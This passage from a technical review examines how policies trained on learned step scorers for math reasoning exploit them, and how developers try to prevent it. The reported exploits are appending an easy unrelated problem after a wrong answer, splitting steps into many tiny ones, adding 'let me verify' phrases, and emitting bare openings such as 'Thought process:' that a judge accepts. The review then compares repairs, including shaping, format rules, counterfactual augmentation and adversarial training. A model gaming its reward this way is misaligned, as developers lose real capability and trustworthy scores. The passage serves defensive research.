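For further evidence, the team scored solutions to hard problems with Math-Shepherd, which had not been used in that training. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the Qwen scorer but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, so it had evidently learned to score well on the Qwen scorer in particular. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 from the Qwen scorer and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. But the two policies solved nearly the same small share of the problems (1.7% and 1.6%), so VeriGate's higher score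 from Math-Shepherd is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that their advantages stay the same if the scorer's errors add the same amount to every credit for a problem or multiply every credit by the same positive factor. A phrase bonus changes the credits unequally when only some of the solutions contain the phrase. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the bonus, as in the GRPO example above.

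Summing later scores also brings back a preference for length. Suppose one wrong solution has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The credits are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short solution, and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. The mean is 1.08, so training discourages both steps of the short solution and encourages the first two steps of the long one.

These faults affect many problems. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46% of the MATH problems and 83% of a harder set. VeriGate thus relies on the scorer for problems that the policy can't solve, which is where Tiwari and colleagues found exploitation. Agrawal, Liu and Huang acknowledge that the scorer's biases can still influence updates on these problems.

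### Step rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, an older idea from reinforcement learning, adds intermediate rewards in a form that cannot change which behaviour earns the most in total. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two versions of it to step scores. One subtracts the solution's mean step score from each score:

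$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

For the pencil solution, the mean score is 0.63. Subtracting it from each step's score gives 0.35, −0.51 and 0.17, which add up to zero apart from rounding, so the total reward depends only on the final answer. The other version adjusts the step rewards so that every correct solution receives as much as the best correct one, and every wrong solution receives less.

Forbes and colleagues tested both new methods on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, with each step labelled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each question, they identified the solutions with the highest total reward. They report that 30% of these top solutions were wrong when the labels were added up, 21% were wrong under Gao and colleagues' differencing, and none were wrong under either new method.

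The zero follows from the arithmetic of the methods, so the test confirms the formulas rather than showing how a policy would behave. The published extended abstract reports no training runs. Its guarantee concerns the total for a whole solution, and many training algorithms credit a step only with the rewards from that step onward. If a phrase adds $b$ to the score of step $k$ in a solution of $K$ steps, the mean rises by $b/K$, and the credit for that step changes by

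$$b - (K-k+1)\,\frac{b}{K} = b\,\frac{k-1}{K}$$

In the last of ten steps, the phrase still receives 90% of its bonus. An algorithm that uses only the total avoids this but ignores the step scores. A developer who wants guidance about individual steps therefore has to accept some of the scorer's errors.

### Format rules

A developer can also forbid particular ways of exploiting the scorer. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer that writes out its check of each step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. They used these verdicts instead of known answers to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

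At first, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then add and solve an easy, unrelated one. In one example, it answered a question about walking speed incorrectly, then multiplied a matrix by a number, and received full marks.

Rahman and colleagues then gave a solution zero reward unless it had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. Under this rule, the policy averaged 47.4% on six problem sets, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on checked answers. As a control, they tried random rewards, which brought no improvement.

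This is the strongest result for training on a learned scorer in this group of experiments, but the reward was the verdict on the whole solution. When the team added the share of correct steps to the reward, exploitation returned despite the format rule:

$$0.4 \times \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{verdict}$$

The policy began to split simple operations into many small steps. For one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between updates 80 and 270, with the same correct answer. If the scorer marks one step as wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only 0.011, so training can exploit even a very small advantage. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

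A format rule blocks only the behaviour it describes. The developer can ban text after the answer because no valid solution needs it. But a ban on "let me verify" would also remove useful checks, and the policy could switch to another phrase that the scorer rewards. To remove the scorer's bias, the developer has to retrain it.

### Laboratory practice

Published accounts only partly describe what laboratories do. According to Gao and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models and DeepSeek's 2024 model DeepSeekMath both used learned rewards in reinforcement learning. The Qwen team used an outcome scorer, while DeepSeek's method included normalised step scores.

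DeepSeek then moved away from step scorers. Cheng and colleagues note that its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1 listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, and also cite the report on the danger that policies will exploit learned rewards. R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, used rewards that a program could verify. These accounts date from 2024 and 2025 and do not show whether laboratories use step scorers to train their current models.

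## Counterfactual data augmentation and other changes to training

Retraining can remove a scorer's learned preference for a phrase, while resetting features inside the scorer or limiting when its scores count leaves that preference in place. Retraining can work if the new training data no longer link the phrase to the label. The most direct way to get such data is counterfactual data augmentation, in which the developer adds edited copies of training examples, with labels that show which edits should change the score and which should not.

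### Three kinds of edited example

On the steps of the pencil solution, the edits look like this:

| Edit | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the phrase from a right step | Let me verify: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | 1 → 1 |
| Add the phrase to a wrong step | 4 × 2 = 6 euros. | Let me verify: 4 × 2 = 6 euros. | 0 → 0 |
| Break the mathematics, keep the phrase | Let me verify: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. | Let me verify: 12 ÷ 3 = 5 packs. | 1 → 0 |

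The first edit trains the scorer to recognize a correct step without the phrase, and the second trains it to recognize an incorrect step even when the phrase is present. The third trains it to use the numbers in the step. Without the third edit, training would only require scores to stay the same after each edit, and a scorer that gave every step 0.5 would fully meet that requirement.

It is easy to overcorrect with the first two edits. Take the thousand solutions from the account of how training teaches a scorer to reward a phrase. The table shows how their success rates change when a developer adds edited copies:

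| Copies added | Right, with the phrase | Right, without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| Right solutions, phrase removed | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 500 of 890 (56%) |
| Wrong solutions, phrase added | 290 of 790 (37%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| Both of these | 290 of 790 (37%) | 500 of 890 (56%) |
| Every solution, phrase toggled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

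Using both edits turns a bonus of 0.375 into a penalty of about 0.2, because one edit supplies only right solutions without the phrase and the other only wrong solutions with it. Toggling avoids this. The developer copies every solution, adds the phrase if it was absent or removes it if it was present, and keeps the label. The copies then include right solutions that gained the phrase and wrong ones that lost it, and the two success rates become

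$$\frac{290 + 210}{400 + 600} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{210 + 290}{600 + 400} = 0.5$$

The same thing happens within any group of solutions. With or without the phrase, 80% of solutions to easy problems are now right, and 20% of solutions to hard ones. The phrase no longer correlates with difficulty either, so using it would not improve the predictions of a scorer that judges difficulty badly.

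A cruder option is to delete the phrase from the training data and from every text the scorer grades later. This works for the exact words deleted, but it also removes the phrase where it does predict a useful check.

### The loss

Write $x_i$ for a training example with label $y_i$, $\tilde{x}_i$ for its toggled copy, and $x'_i$ for a copy with the mathematics broken, which exists only if the original was right. With $\ell$ for the usual cross-entropy, the loss is

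$$L = \sum_i \left[\,\ell(R(x_i), y_i) + \ell(R(\tilde{x}_i), y_i) + \lambda\left(R(x_i) - R(\tilde{x}_i)\right)^2\right] + \sum_{i:\, y_i = 1} \ell(R(x'_i), 0)$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises score differences within a pair. If a wrong step scores 0.45 without the phrase and 0.55 with it, the pair adds $0.01\lambda$ to the loss.

With labelled copies in the data, an ideal scorer would ignore the phrase even at $\lambda = 0$. Real training stops well short of that ideal, and the penalty speeds it up by acting on each pair directly. The penalty also requires less information than the other terms, because the developer only has to know that two texts deserve the same label, not what that label is. It can therefore use unlabelled solutions.

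On its own, though, the penalty only shrinks the bonus. Consider a scorer whose only input is whether the phrase is present. It gives $a$ to solutions with the phrase and $b$ to the others, and trains on the original thousand solutions. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, which makes the algebra simple, it minimises

$$0.4\,(a - 0.725)^2 + 0.6\,(b - 0.35)^2 + \lambda\,(a-b)^2$$

and setting both derivatives to zero gives

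$$a - b = \frac{0.375}{1 + \lambda / 0.24}$$

The bonus falls to 0.07 at $\lambda = 1$ and to 0.009 at $\lambda = 10$. Some edits accidentally damage the mathematics, so the scores for those pairs should differ, but a very large $\lambda$ heavily penalizes that difference.

Several published methods use parts of this recipe, and others take a different approach. None of the teams below reports testing verification phrases, so their results only show what such training can do about other faults.

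### Breaking a step and recomputing the rest

The third kind of edit can make a solution contradict itself, for example if someone changes 4 packs to 5 in the first line but leaves the next line as "4 × 2". A scorer could then learn to spot the contradiction without learning to check the division.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this by writing each example in formal logic before turning it into prose. Their program builds a chain of inferences from rule templates, and a symbolic prover confirms each inference. The program then corrupts one intermediate step in a way that suits its template, for instance by treating "exactly one of these is true" as "both or neither", and recomputes every later step from the corrupted result. For most error types, the program discards the example unless the prover confirms that the corrupted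 conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps.

This produces two chains that match up to a known step and are each coherent after it. In an example about a baker, the corrupted chain includes the inference that baking brings him joy before establishing a fact the inference depends on. It still reaches the same conclusion as the correct chain, so labeling each step by the final outcome would have marked every step as correct.

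Chi and Wang trained scorers on 20,000 examples and used them to pick one of eight solutions on seven sets of logic problems. These are the average accuracies they print:

| Selection method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best scorer trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Chi and Wang's scorer | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Majority vote | 0.574 | 0.540 |
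| Perfect selection | 0.860 | 0.800 |

The gain over the other trained scorers is small, and the comparison with majority voting is doubtful for Llama. The seven printed results for majority voting average 0.609, not 0.574, which would put majority voting ahead of the new scorer. On one test set, majority voting beats perfect selection, which is impossible, so at least one figure is a misprint.

Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, the Llama scorer's average F1 rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached 56.5, though it started from a different base model.

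The translation into prose uses the same background, names and descriptions for both chains, which should keep style from revealing the label. But no pair varies the style while keeping the logic, so the data contain only the third kind of edit. One of the eleven error types, found in 5.9% of the examples, is a valid inference repeated after the chain has already established its conclusion. A scorer trained on these examples may learn to give lower scores to rechecking, including the rechecking that would have caught the false price of the pencils.

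### Tied scores for answers to the wrong question

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues present CROME in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026). It comes closest to full counterfactual data augmentation because it combines edits that should change the score with pairs that should tie. They built it for reward models that score whole answers and did not test it on step scorers.

For each question, a large language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To create pairs that should score equally, the team takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so their remaining differences shouldn't matter.

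Nobody has to name the superficial features in advance, which is the main attraction of the method. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right] = \log\left(2\cosh\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) \approx \log 2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8}$$

For small differences this is the squared penalty from the loss above, apart from a constant. (The paper's formula for the total loss prints this term with the wrong sign, which would reward large differences, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

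The team trained on general preference data and kept only the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. The table shows percentage accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM, an earlier method, augments the data with answers to other questions.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general preferences) | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
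| reWordBench (edits that preserve meaning) | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
| Right answer shorter by at least 100 tokens | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The last two rows matter most here. CROME never trained on the edits in reWordBench, which include paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text, but it did better than the baseline on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit. On the test that appends code, however, its accuracy was 31% lower than the baseline's.

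In another experiment, the team replaced the attributes with superficial ones such as emoji, length and formatting, and performance on RewardBench dropped sharply. So more rewritten text alone doesn't explain the benefit.

Pairing steps with an unrelated question may not stop a step scorer from rewarding a phrase such as "let me verify". The step "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" is worthless in a problem about the speed of a train, with or without the phrase, so both versions should get the same low score. But a scorer can meet this target by scoring every step that doesn't fit the problem near zero, while still giving steps that do fit a higher score when they contain the phrase. The scorers that Xu and colleagues tested already reacted strongly to a mismatched question, so a scorer could easily learn to do this. Training can rule it out by adding or removing the phrase in steps that fit the problem.

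### Openings with nothing after them

A policy in training sometimes gets its reward for an opening sentence alone. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this when they used a language model to judge whether the policy's answers matched reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

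As a repair, they drew 20,000 examples from a judge's existing training set of 160,000, had GPT-4o-mini answer the questions step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical one is a statement that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to the original data. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten openings and symbols they used for testing.

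The fairest comparison is with an earlier judge that has the same 7-billion-parameter base model and trained on the 160,000 examples alone. The table shows how often each judge accepted an empty answer on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions where the problem was comparatively stubborn:

| Answer | Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training (%) | 160,000 examples (%) | With 20,000 openings added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
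| A blank space | 17.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| "Thought process:" | 20.3 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 22.1 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary judge training cut the acceptance rates by a third to three fifths, and the added openings removed most of what was left. The new judge's chance-corrected agreement with human verdicts on normal answers was 0.90, so it hadn't simply become stricter. A fairly small set of examples also protected against unseen openings, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to cover many verification phrases with edits to a few.

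The labels can't be used unchanged to train step scorers. An opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" is wrong as a complete answer but not as a step, and a scorer that learned to give it a zero would penalise most good solutions in their first line. The openings would make sense as negative examples for the score of a finished solution, where they would guard against the one-sentence solutions that Tiwari and colleagues saw.

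Zhao, Liu and colleagues name self-verification as one of the kinds of wording they did not study and recommend it for future work.

### Removing a correlation with length

CoLD, by Zheng and colleagues, corrects length bias in step scorers by treating length as a number to decorrelate from the score. Training doesn't compare edited pairs, despite the word "counterfactually" in the paper's full title. The tests use padded copies of solutions.

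The method has three parts. One subtracts a fixed amount per token from each score. Another is a second model, the bias estimator, which learns how much of a score is due to length. Zheng and colleagues can train it for an existing scorer, whose corrected score is $r^* = r - \lambda b$. The estimator's main loss is

$$\rho_{\text{wrong}}^2 + \rho_{\text{right}}^2$$

where each $\rho$ is the correlation between corrected score and step length, computed separately for wrong and right steps. A cross-entropy term keeps the corrected score from losing its connection with correctness. The third part trains the scorer and the estimator together, pushing the scorer's correlation with length towards zero and the estimator's away from it.

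Computing the correlation separately for right and wrong steps is a sensible precaution. If right steps really are longer on average, a good scorer's output should correlate with length overall, but not necessarily within each group. The joint version penalises the overall correlation instead.

Zheng and colleagues tested selection among 16 candidates per problem, eight original solutions and eight padded ones. With a scorer trained on PRM800K, the results were:

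| Policy | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Length | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8 → 49.2 | 556 → 313 | 71.0 → 73.8 | 325 → 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 → 37.2 | 555 → 376 | 59.5 → 61.4 | 336 → 239 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4 → 31.4 | 411 → 309 | 59.1 → 60.3 | 288 → 243 |

The selected solutions are shorter partly because the test deliberately padded half of the candidates. Choosing a plain solution over its own padded copy shortens the result without changing the answer. This can't explain the gains in accuracy, which require choosing a different answer, but most of those gains are between 0 and 2 points.

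On Llama's solutions, the full method averaged 61.5% over the two sets, compared with 57.9% for the uncorrected scorer. The fixed penalty and the separately trained estimator each reached 58.2% alone and 60.1% together, so a useful improvement is possible without retraining the scorer.

The final formula has an odd property. With $\sigma(b)$ for the estimator's output, squeezed between 0 and 1, the corrected score in the joint version is

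$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) = (r - c)\,\sigma(b)$$

Since $r$ is below 1, setting the constant $c$ to 1.1 makes the bracket negative for every step, so a larger estimated bias always lowers the score. With $c = 0.7$, a larger estimated bias raises the score of any step whose original score was above 0.7. This setting still worked best for one of the three policies, so some of the improvement may have little to do with removing length bias.

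A developer could apply the same idea to a phrase by replacing length with a 1 or 0 for whether the phrase is present. The developer would then not need edited texts, but the guarantee would be weaker. If the scorer adds 0.1 for the phrase in algebra and subtracts 0.1 in geometry, the correlation could be zero even though the phrase affects every score. A penalty on pairs of original and edited texts would catch both effects.

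### Where edited data go wrong

Developers can only toggle phrases they have thought of. If the scorer loses its bonus for "let me verify" but keeps one for "going over this again", a policy in training is rewarded for switching to the second phrase. A developer can toggle a whole family of phrases and hold some back to see whether the effect spreads, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues did with their openings, but the family still includes only phrases that someone listed.

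Editing can also introduce a new spurious feature. If the policy writes all the correct steps and GPT-4o writes all the broken ones, the scorer can do well by recognising GPT-4o's style. A program can add or remove a phrase without changing the style of the rest of the step, but breaking the mathematics usually requires a language model. In that case, the safest course is to have the same model rewrite the correct steps too, without changing what they claim.

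Edits made by people can also strengthen spurious correlations. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Human editors had made small changes to sentences so that the correct label was different. The edits strengthened an existing link between words like "not" and the label "contradiction". On test sentences where that link misleads, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same amount of unedited data.

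Joshi and He also explain how edits can make a model neglect features that matter. In their linear example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. There are two groups of real features, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and one spurious group, $s$. Each group is normally distributed around $y$ times its own mean vector, with variance 1. The squared lengths of the mean vectors are $m$ for $r_1$, $1-m$ for $r_2$, and 1 for $s$. Least-squares training on these data gives weight to all three groups.

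Now suppose we add a copy of every example, with $r_1$ moved to the opposite side and the label flipped. The copies keep $r_2$ and $s$ unchanged, so neither predicts the label over the whole dataset. Training therefore gives both a weight of zero, which removes the real feature $r_2$ along with the spurious feature $s$.

To see which model is worse, compare each with the best model that uses only the real features, on new data where $s$ is unrelated to the label. Working through the algebra gives these mean squared differences in prediction:

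$$\text{no edits: } \frac{1}{6} \qquad\qquad \text{only } r_1 \text{ edited: } \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

If the edited features carry a quarter of the real signal ($m = 0.25$), the error is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them. The edits increase the error whenever $m$ is below 0.5. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, which does not match the direct calculation, but the conclusion is the same.

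For a step scorer, $r_1$ might be correct arithmetic and $r_2$ the use of the right quantities. If every broken copy contains an arithmetic slip, the scorer may stop detecting wrong quantities and score "At 3 euros a pack, that is 4 × 3 = 12 euros" as correct, even though the packs cost 2 euros. Toggled copies don't cause this problem, because they change neither the quantities nor the label. A developer can reduce the risk from label-flipping edits by breaking steps in many different ways and keeping plenty of unedited examples.

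Real language models showed the same pattern. Joshi and He trained one on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 copies in which editors had inserted words. It scored 79.3% on tests with insertions but only 55.0% on tests with negations. A model trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 74.9% and 69.3%. Adding more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved performance on a different dataset. Adding more edits of the same kind helped less and less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data worked better. Both models they compared were small by current standards, and the edited data already gave no benefit with the stronger one.

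Sometimes the phrase should affect the score because it changes the chance of success. In the pencil example, adding "Let me check that product" raised that chance from 0.375 to 0.75. Adding or removing the phrase while keeping the label would give both versions the same label, and the penalty would push their scores together even though their chances of success differ.

A scorer of validity doesn't have this problem. For a success scorer, the developer has to estimate $d$, the true change in success probability, and penalise only the part of the score change that it doesn't explain:

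$$\lambda\left(R(x) - R(\tilde{x}) - d\right)^2$$

Estimating $d$ accurately for a single prefix takes many rollouts. With 8 rollouts for each version, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 0.25, and reducing it to 0.05 may take 200 rollouts for each. Averaging the estimates over 1,000 similar prefixes brings the sampling error below 0.01 with only 8 rollouts for each version. A developer could therefore use an average $d$ for each of a few broad situations, such as steps before and after the first answer.

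### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training looks for a scorer's weaknesses automatically, so nobody has to list them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a paper since published at ICML 2026, train two models against each other. A generator receives a correct step and rewrites it, and the scorer judges the result. The generator's reward is

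$$r_G = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the new step is wrong and the scorer accepts it} \\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if the new step is wrong and the scorer rejects it} \\ -1 & \text{if the new step is still right} \end{cases}$$

The scorer gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns, with five updates each. Half of the steps used to train the scorer come from the reference solutions in MATH, and half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the scorer can still detect tricks the generator used earlier.

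The generator's errors became subtler over time. On a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it ignored a condition in the question, and towards the end it took a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues used the scorer to guide four policies on five sets of problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest competing scorer, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set drawn from an Indian entrance examination. But the entries in their table give average gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The largest average gain in the table is 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench.

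They also trained Gemma-3-12B against the scorer, which is the harder test for any repair:

| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.8 | 43.2 |
| Correct final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 |
| ReST-MCTS scorer | 83.0 | 51.6 |
| Adversarially trained scorer | 86.8 | 58.6 |

The policy got better at solving problems, so any faults left in the scorer did not ruin the training. The team doesn't report whether the policy's wording changed.

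The method has a weak point in how it decides whether a generated step is wrong. The plain-language summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* for ICML describes fast automatic mathematical checks. In the 2025 text, these checks compare the step with the reference solution on text similarity, matching nouns and numbers, and the order of operations. A correct step in unusual words could fail such a comparison, and the scorer would then learn to reject it.

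The generator also explores only some of the ways wording can affect scores. It loses a point for producing a right step, even if added wording raises that step's score, so it can discover that a phrase raises scores only by attaching the phrase to a wrong step. If "let me verify" makes the scorer more lenient, the generator should learn to use the phrase often, and the scorer will then train on many wrong steps that contain it.

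This could replace the bonus with a penalty. Suppose the phrase appears in 1% of the reference steps and half of the generator's wrong steps. If the training mix has equal numbers of both, only 2% of the steps that contain the phrase are right. The scorer would likely learn to give lower scores to steps with the phrase, even when it introduces a useful check. The generator would then drop the phrase, but its earlier steps would stay in the training mix and preserve the penalty. A developer could prevent this by looking for phrases that the generator has started to overuse and adding or removing them in both right and wrong steps.
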